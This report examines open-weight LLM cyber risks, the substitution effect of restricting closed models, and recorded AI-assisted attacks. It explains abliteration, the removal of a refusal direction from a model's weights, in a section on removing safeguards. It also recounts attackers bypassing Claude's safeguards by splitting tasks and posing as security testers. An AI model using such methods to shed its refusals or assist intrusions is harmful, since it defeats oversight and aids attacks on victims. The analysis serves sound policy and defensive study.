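A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to judge beforehand what a determined attacker could turn the model into. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues describe "malicious fine-tuning", in which they trained the finished model further to make it as dangerous as they could. For cyber, they gave it coding tools and trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges.

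The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. OpenAI also compared it with other open-weight models and concluded that gpt-oss did not substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses, because it measures what an attacker would use. But OpenAI could try only the training methods and tools it had in 2025, while people can improve on them for as long as copies of the model exist. The result also depended on gpt-oss being a fairly weak model. The same test on a model like GLM-5.3 would have made the comparison with o3 far less reassuring.

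Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights because the model can find and exploit flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, vetted security partners evaluated the model. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying a weight release for safety. Concordia AI has worked with Z.ai on a framework for managing such risks, so Wagner is not fully independent.

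Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, on schedule. A fixed delay is a weaker promise than a capability threshold, because the release goes ahead when the delay ends unless the developer changes its mind. The delay also gave defenders only two weeks, and many fixes take longer. Z.ai did warn outsiders and publish a set of scores, which is more than many open-weight developers have done. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic impose for their most capable security models.

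Z.ai also described three protections: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. The other two apply when people use GLM-5.3 through a service that runs them, so they have no effect on an attacker who downloads the model and runs it privately.

The licence adds little protection against criminals. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news article, companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a service. The DeepLearning.AI article instead describes the licence as MIT, a standard licence with no such condition. Reviewing large hosting companies could improve monitoring, since many users will rent access rather than buy hardware, but it would not stop criminals from running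 the model privately.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment on 23 July, so an independent warning was available before the planned date. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on networks. AISI saw similar behaviour from DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but did it after a few more requests.

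OpenAI and Meta, which both release some model weights, have written cyber thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to the safety frameworks of DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. Government reviews may not make up for weak frameworks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary process for reviewing the cyber risks of new models did not appear to cover open ones.

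### Removing the safeguards

An open-weight model's refusals depend on its parameters, which anyone who has them can change. One way is fine-tuning, in which an attacker collects examples of a model answering harmful requests and trains the downloaded model on them until it stops refusing.

Abliteration is quicker because it needs no further training. The attacker gives the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records its internal signal for each request as a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, *r*, that is closely connected with refusing. The attacker scales *r* to length one, then replaces each table of parameters *W* that writes to these signals with *W* − *r r*ᵀ*W*, which removes whatever *W* would have written in the direction of *r*. The model can then no longer represent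 refusal in the usual way, but it keeps most of its other abilities.

Anthropic's researchers made an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, Kumari reports. It refused less and still performed most ordinary tasks.

Classifiers, monitoring and bans are not part of the weights, so they don't apply when someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can't delete the copies people already have, whereas the developer of a closed model can tighten its classifiers the same day.

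Developers could make harmful retraining harder, for example by leaving certain material out of the original training data. This is difficult for cyber capabilities, because a model that learns to repair flaws in code also learns much of what it needs to exploit them.

### How substitution reduces the benefit

A simple formula shows how much substitution matters:

attacks prevented = *A* × *b* × (1 − *s*)

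*A* is the number of attempted attacks that would succeed with an unguarded model, *b* is the share that the restriction or safeguards block, and *s* is the share of blocked attacks that succeed anyway with a substitute. As an invented example, suppose *A* is 1,000 and *b* is 0.9, so the developer blocks 900 attacks. If *s* is 0.2, 180 of these succeed with another model and the developer has prevented 720. If *s* is 0.8, the same safeguards prevent only 180.

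Skill affects *s* because an expert can make a weaker model useful by choosing targets, correcting its mistakes and building tools around it. A novice may not be able to run it at all. Suppose the 900 blocked attackers include 100 experts with an *s* of 0.9 and 800 novices with an *s* of 0.3. The safeguards then prevent 570 attacks, only 10 of them by experts. If experts cause most of the damage, the number of attacks prevented overstates the benefit.

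Cost is a fairly small obstacle to misuse. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In Vals' tests, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. Buying hardware to run a large model privately is far more expensive, but an attacker can often rent it or use a hosting company that does little to vet its customers.

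Low prices also compensate for poor reliability by making repeated attempts affordable. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network once in ten runs. If that is its true success rate and the runs are independent, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Failed attempts have no consequences in the simulation, but in a real network the first one might alert the defenders and make later attempts harder. An attacker with many possible victims can avoid this by trying each of them once.

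Because open-weight models lag behind, *s* changes over time. Suppose the 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over a year, and *s* is 0.2 until an open-weight model catches up and 0.8 afterwards. The restriction then prevents 360 attacks in the year if the lag is four months and 495 if it is seven, an increase of 45 for each additional month.

*s* also depends on the target. A thief can probably use a much weaker model to attack Harrow than to attack a bank. In July, *s* may already have been fairly high for small, neglected networks but still low for hardened ones.

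For some requests, an attacker may get more help from GLM-5.3, which is free to download, than from Fable 5, the guarded version of Anthropic's best model. When Fable 5's classifiers detect hacking, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at exploit development but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at this skill, it would help an attacker more than Fable 5 would.

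The formula leaves out attackers who choose an open-weight model from the start, perhaps for privacy, since no closed developer has a chance to block them. It also leaves out attacks that defenders would have prevented with the restricted model. Both omissions make restriction look better than it is.

### Measuring what an open-weight release adds

A developer can argue that publishing weights adds little risk when a similar model is already available for download. Moonshot could have made this argument in July by comparing Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, and Z.ai could have made it in August by comparing GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3. Each step looks moderate on some measures. But between June and August, the best open-weight models went from stalling a third of the way through the simulated network to sometimes completing it, and then to rivalling Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

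The central point of the substitution argument is sound. If another developer would have published an equally capable model two months later, the release adds about two months of risk. The weights remain available forever, but attackers would have had the same ability anyway once the second model was out. This is also the best answer to the claim that every open-weight release does permanent harm.

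But the developer has to know what its competitors would have done. Its release may also have caused part of what it treats as inevitable, because competitors can study its weights, retrain them, or hurry to match the release. A developer can avoid this problem by withholding its weights until a competitor publishes equally capable ones, but then it can never release first.

### Whether restricting closed models is worth it

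The argument that restricting access to closed models is futile has become stronger since April. Open-weight models are cheap, their safeguards are weak, and they followed Mythos Preview on at least one important test within five months. If every serious attacker can switch to them, the false blocks and identity checks on closed models hinder honest users without reducing misuse.

That conclusion holds only if *s* is close to one, which the evidence doesn't support for all attacks. In Vals' harder scenario, DeepSeek met six fewer objectives than OpenAI's restricted model, and a failure at one stage can end a real attack. The strongest closed models can also take over a network like Zero Energy, which even GPT-5.6 Sol could not do. For attacks on well-defended targets, restriction still withholds capabilities that an attacker probably can't get by downloading a model.

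Anthropic presented Project Glasswing as a way for defenders to begin securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. It does not claim that it can keep offensive cyber capabilities from attackers indefinitely. According to SC Media, Anthropic thought many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. It expects defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition.

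Defenders seem to have used the time. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more high- and critical-severity flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. A post reproduced by Mediafax describes a study that compared 13 companies in Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not join. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws in that comparison, but only about 40% more in a comparison with 26 large companies outside China. The smaller figure is probably fairer, because the Chinese companies differ from Glasswing's members in many other ways. Anthropic chose the members, so even the smaller difference may partly reflect the kind of company it invited.

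But most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported were still unfixed in November, so the extra time from restriction mainly helps organisations that can repair their own software quickly, and helps Harrow much less.

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need these models too. Defenders can run the models privately, without sending source code or customer data to another company, and no company can change or withdraw them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web. Vals' chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, thinks low prices help companies test their own systems. Harrow's tester, who would struggle to get Anthropic's Red Team Access as an individual, could use GLM-5.3 without needing approval.

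Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers Delangue's claim overstated. He points out that a ransomware group can change its methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do. This is a good reply where defence depends on slow institutions, but less so for Hugging Face, whose engineers can put a new model to work immediately. Developers could also act on it without giving up open weights altogether. Z.ai gave security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before everyone else, and a developer could extend that period to several months so that more software makers have time to fix the flaws the partners find. The extension would achieve little if Moonshot or DeepSeek published an equally capable model in the meantime.

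## What recorded attacks show about misuse

Published accounts of real attacks show which models attackers have used and what happened when a developer cut off their access. The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic and Google. Anthropic investigates suspicious use of its model Claude, and Google does the same for Gemini. Google's security firm, Mandiant, also investigates break-ins at other organisations, where the attackers may have used any model or none.

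### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, in a hacking campaign. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

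The group's software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by value. People chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from looking for flaws to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

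Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of its requests, which peaked at several per second. The 80–90% figure measures how the group divided the work, so it doesn't show how much the group could have done without Claude. The group mostly used existing open-source hacking tools, many of which a skilled team could have run with ordinary scripts, though probably more slowly.

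The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because they included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries.

The pretext got past Claude's safeguards at first, but the sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and the authorities, and then improved its cyber classifiers. By then some intrusions had succeeded, and Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams.

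Many outsiders doubted the account. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. In Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, the security specialist Kevin Beaumont complained that the report lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attacker. Other experts questioned how autonomous the operation was, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. DeepLearning.AI's *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* adds that some thought the agents of the time could not do such work, and that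 a few successes among dozens of targets did not match the dramatic claims.

Beaumont's complaint is the most serious, because only Anthropic had the records of what Claude did, so nobody else could check the 80–90% figure. The low success rate is compatible with that figure, since a model can do most of the work in an operation even if most of its attempts fail. LeCun's charge concerns Anthropic's motives, and an attack that used a closed model is a poor argument for restricting open ones. Doubts about capability have weakened since AISI's tests in April 2026, in which a model took over a whole simulated network. The tests make Anthropic's account more plausible but don't confirm it.

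### Later attacks that used Claude

The espionage campaign went further than an extortion case that Anthropic found in June 2025 and reported that August. In the earlier case, the attacker began with compromised VPNs, which remote staff use to connect to their organization's network, and people directed the operation throughout.

By 2026, many kinds of attackers were using the more automated approach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes indicators of compromise for several of them, which partly answers Beaumont's complaint. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which Anthropic sells to the general public.

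One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

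Another set of attackers appeared to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker also copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. The group had Claude search for flaws around the clock, including while its members were away. One search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month. The group also used its own test machines to confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

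In the spring of 2026 one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, along with their software suppliers. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, including people's political opinions.

Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks. The cases of the activist and the students support this, although the students were studying computing and one of them had worked at a security company. Anthropic also reports that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords and deceptive emails, and exploited systems whose owners had not installed fixes. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step.

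In these cases, attackers did much of the damage with generally available models, using simpler methods against weaker targets than the developers' cyber thresholds describe. A thief could attack Harrow the same way, and a developer could meet every commitment about its most capable model without making that attack harder.

### Malware and services for criminals

Some malware sends requests to a language model while it runs on a victim's device. In November 2025, Google reported the first examples it had seen. One was PROMPTSTEAL, also called LameHug, which used Qwen, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands to run on the victim's computer. It accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's hosting service. According to Mynavi News' *AIを悪用するマルウェア登場、オンデマンドでコード生成* (2025), the Russian group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, although Google thought it was still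 in development. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, used Gemini to disguise its own code and seemed unfinished.

The malware PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest recorded case of an attack with an open-weight model, Qwen. The attackers used a hosted copy instead of running the model privately, so the host could in principle have seen the requests and cut off access. Makers of such malware have a reason to keep using hosted models, because a large model would be slow and conspicuous on a victim's computer.

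Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes PROMPTSPY, spyware for Android phones that used Gemini to interpret the screen and decide what to press. The security company ESET had found it first. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it, but the makers had designed PROMPTSPY so they could give it a new Gemini key at any time.

The same report describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google discovered the plan and worked with the tool's maker, which may have prevented the attack. Google does not think the criminals used Gemini, but it has "high confidence" that they used some AI model. Its published evidence is mainly the style of the code, which included textbook explanations and an invented severity score. This is good evidence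 that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw it uses.

Criminals also sell access to models. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a chatbot presented as having its own model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards its makers had bypassed. Other sellers offer leading commercial models and jailbroken ones for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Some offers are fraudulent. Anthropic found a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details. So an attacker who says they used Claude may be mistaken.

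### The models behind exploit_agent

In November 2026 Google reported finding an attack program called exploit_agent on a server that the operator had left open to the internet. The program monitored security fixes to popular web software, identified the flaw each fix repaired, wrote an exploit for it, and ran the exploit without asking a person. Google considers this the first case it has seen of attackers fully automating both finding and exploiting flaws. The program would be well suited to an attack on Harrow.

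Help Net Security reports that Exploit_agent was connected to several "frontier and local LLMs", but Google's account names none of them. The frontier models were probably closed, and OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* describes them as commercial. The local models presumably had open weights, since the operator could run them on private hardware. The operator may have used local models for requests that the commercial ones refused, or to save money.

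The server also held stolen data, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not disclose the number of victims or the operator's identity, and did not establish that the program's own exploits had obtained the stolen data. The discovery therefore shows that somebody built an automatic attacker and probably broke into some websites, but it does not show how well the automation worked.

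| Case | Model | Access to weights | What the model did | How it came to light | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, June 2025 | Claude | Closed | Assisted people who directed the attack | Anthropic's investigation | Account bans |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Claude | Closed | 80–90% of the tactical work | Sustained activity | Account bans, after some intrusions |
| PROMPTSTEAL, 2025 | Qwen | Open, on a hosted service | Wrote commands for malware | Analysis of the malware | Not reported |
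| PROMPTSPY, 2026 | Gemini | Closed | Operated a victim's phone | ESET's discovery of the malware | Google disabled the attackers' assets |
| Zero-day exploit, reported May 2026 | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Unknown | Probably helped find the flaw and write the exploit | Google's investigation | Google and the toolmaker, possibly before any use |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | Claude | Closed | Helped at every stage | Anthropic's investigation | Disruption by Anthropic |
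| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Claude | Closed | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Anthropic's investigation | Account bans |
| Chinese-speaking group, 2026 | Claude | Closed | Searched for flaws and assisted intrusions | Anthropic's investigation | Account bans and more monitoring |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Claude, apparently with others | Closed in Claude's case | Wrote exploits and searched targets | Anthropic's investigation | Disruption by Anthropic |
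| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Several, unnamed | Apparently both | Found fixed flaws, wrote and ran exploits | An exposed server | Not reported |

The break-in at Hugging Face in July does not belong in the table, because no malicious user was involved.

### Whether attackers prefer closed models

Most of the recorded attackers used closed models, and many worked hard to get access to them. In May Google reported that state-backed groups and criminals continued to use commercial models, even though criminals could buy AI tools on underground markets. Some attackers tried to register paid accounts automatically. One group linked to China used software to pool accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

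Other attackers steal access to AI models. Mandiant investigated several cases in which intruders used a company's cloud account to run AI models at its expense. Help Net Security reports that the fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in total in the worst cases. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic says every attempt failed.

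Attackers may have reasons to steal access to a closed model even when a free download would work equally well, so such theft does not necessarily mean that closed models are better for attackers. Anthropic lists three benefits of a stolen key: the thief can resell it, run attacks at the owner's expense, and make the activity look like the owner's. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model still has to pay for computing power, so a stolen key may be cheaper even if the two models are equally good.

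Attackers can also use stolen cloud accounts to get the computing power to run open-weight models. In one intrusion, the attacker sought more graphics hardware to keep AI workloads running, according to SecurityBrief US. Theft of this kind therefore doesn't always show that attackers prefer closed models.

Attackers' preference for closed models may also have changed since these attacks were recorded. Anthropic's cases end in August 2026, and on 28 August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Claude Mythos Preview on one exploit-writing test. Until then, the open models that attackers could have chosen instead were clearly weaker.

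### What attackers do after a ban

In recorded cases, attackers who lose an account, or expect to, usually find another way into the same closed models. The ShinyHunters affiliates moved their work onto AI keys stolen from victims and used one for about three weeks. Google found that pooled and disposable accounts similarly protect attackers from bans. Attackers can therefore replace a lost account without switching models.

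Stolen keys weaken safeguards that depend on the developer knowing its users. Requests made with a stolen key seem to come from a legitimate customer, perhaps one with a long and harmless history. The developer can still refuse a dangerous request, but it has less reason to suspect an ambiguous one.

None of the cases in the table shows a banned user moving to an open-weight model. Exploit_agent comes closest, because it used both open-weight and closed models, but Google did not report that its operator had lost access to a closed model first. The lack of examples is very weak evidence of how often people switch, because a developer normally loses track of users after banning them, so its records would not show a switch. In its 2025 report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude.

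### Whether attacks have changed since April 2026

Google's figures show more exploitation in 2026. According to Help Net Security, both disclosed flaws and exploited ones nearly doubled between January and August. Attackers exploited an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025, compared with 22 in August 2026. OKDIARIO gives the average for 2026 as 11 a month. If that average covers January to August, January to July averaged about 9.4 a month, and most of the increase over 2025 came from August.

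That month's increase is hard to attribute to either restricted models or new open-weight models. Mythos Preview had been available only to vetted users since April. GLM-5.3's weights came out too late in August to explain much of it, though Kimi K3's were due by late July. Google's numbers also cover all attackers, whether or not they used AI. The rise in disclosed flaws is even harder to interpret, because defenders in Project Glasswing were finding and reporting many flaws.

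There is better evidence that attacks have become faster. In late August attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Researchers used AI to build working exploits within a day. Four days later an attacker who had probably also used AI launched exploits against hundreds of organisations, according to OKDIARIO. Microsoft detected AI agents that searched for accidentally published access keys and used them to steal data from its cloud service, in one case within five minutes. Google found that attackers had used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a login-theft campaign in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

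Free tools for automated security testing may have contributed to this. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Google thinks such tools make attacks faster but easier to detect, because they leave more traces. The tools need a model to work, but attackers can often choose which one, so one developer's release commitment has limited influence over them.

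Severity is harder to compare. GTG-1002, a state group, got into a handful of its roughly 30 targets in 2025, while the activist got into at least 14 of 42, or a third, in the spring of 2026. The technology companies that GTG-1002 attacked are harder targets than the political parties that the activist attacked, so the higher rate does not show that attacks had become more successful. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and warns that they are not typical.

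Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026. Anthropic suggests this is because safeguards greatly reduce what attackers can do with the models. It may also be because few people could use Mythos and Fable had been on the market for less than three months. When Fable 5 blocks a request, an Opus model answers it, so Anthropic may have counted some attempts to misuse Fable as misuse of Opus. The finding is still modest evidence that the restrictions kept the strongest models out of the attacks that Anthropic discovered. It doesn't show that fewer attacks took place, because attackers did serious damage with the weaker models.

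### What investigators can and cannot see

The developer of a closed model can search its own records for misuse, but nobody can do this when an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Published cases would therefore mostly involve closed models even if attackers used both kinds equally. Suppose 1,000 attackers use each kind. If developers find and report 20% of those using closed models, and investigators find and report 1% of those using open-weight models from traces on victims' networks or exposed servers, the record will contain 200 cases with closed models and 10 with open-weight ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that about 95% of attackers use closed models.

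Investigators also find careless attackers more easily. GTG-1002 was unusually active, the operator of exploit_agent left a server open, and one ShinyHunters affiliate exposed passwords and server addresses. An attacker who makes a few ordinary-looking requests a week is much less likely to appear in a report. The record may therefore overstate how automated AI-assisted attacks are and how often attackers get caught.

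Developers also select cases before publication. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because it knew enough about what their users had done. The sample is useful for studying methods, but it leaves out users who revealed little, and its size does not measure how common misuse is.

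Companies also have reason to publish attacks they disrupted, which show that their monitoring works, and to leave out the embarrassing ones they missed. Anthropic and Google deserve credit for publishing cases in which attackers succeeded with their models, but outsiders can't tell how many similar cases they left out.

Investigators working from the victim's side often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. They may find code in a style that models tend to produce, as Google did with the zero-day exploit, but ordinary programmers now use AI too, and an attacker can ask a model to write differently. Counting published exploits doesn't help much either. Help Net Security reported that after the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of AI-generated exploits appeared online, but they didn't work.

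Even a complete list of attacks would not show the effect of release commitments, because there is no comparison group. Over the same months, closed and open-weight models improved, free attack tools appeared, and defenders made a large effort to fix flaws. Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't may no longer be possible. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity".

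### Data that would help

Each month, developers could publish the number of accounts they banned for cyber misuse, by model, and the number they reviewed. Without the number reviewed, readers couldn't tell whether a rise in bans came from more misuse or from more staff looking for it. Anthropic could also repeat its study of 832 accounts for the following year, using the same selection rules. The first study ends just before the April restriction, so a second would at least allow a comparison of similar samples from before and after it.

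To measure substitution, researchers need to know what happens to attackers after a ban. Developers of closed models and companies that host open-weight models could compare technical identifiers of banned users, ideally without revealing who the users are. If they followed 200 banned attackers and found 60 attempting similar attacks with another model, at least 30% would have switched. The true share could be much higher, since the comparison would miss anyone running a model privately. The comparison could also harm honest security testers if one company's mistaken ban led others to reject them.

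Firms that investigate break-ins could record whether they found signs of AI use, which model was used, and how sure they are. They should do this even when they find no signs, because otherwise only the striking cases get counted. When investigators recover an attacker's server, as Google did with exploit_agent, they may be able to identify the models directly. Publishing the names of the local models would show which open-weight releases attackers use and would do little to help other attackers.

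Two independent lists of attacks can also be used to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose Anthropic identifies 100 campaigns that used Claude, and investigators working for victims identify 50, of which 10 are also on Anthropic's list. Anthropic then seems to identify about one campaign in five, which suggests a total of around 500. The real total would probably be higher, because careless attackers are likely to appear on both lists. Such overlaps occur. In July 2026 Microsoft described how attackers were using hotel networks to infect guests' devices, and in September Anthropic described the same methods in its account of the Russian espionage group.

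Researchers could also use model release dates to test whether attackers switch to open-weight models. If many attackers had been waiting for a good one, attempts to misuse Claude and Gemini should have fallen after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A fall could also mean attackers had become better at hiding, but it would suggest switching if it was largest among users whose requests the safeguards had recently blocked.
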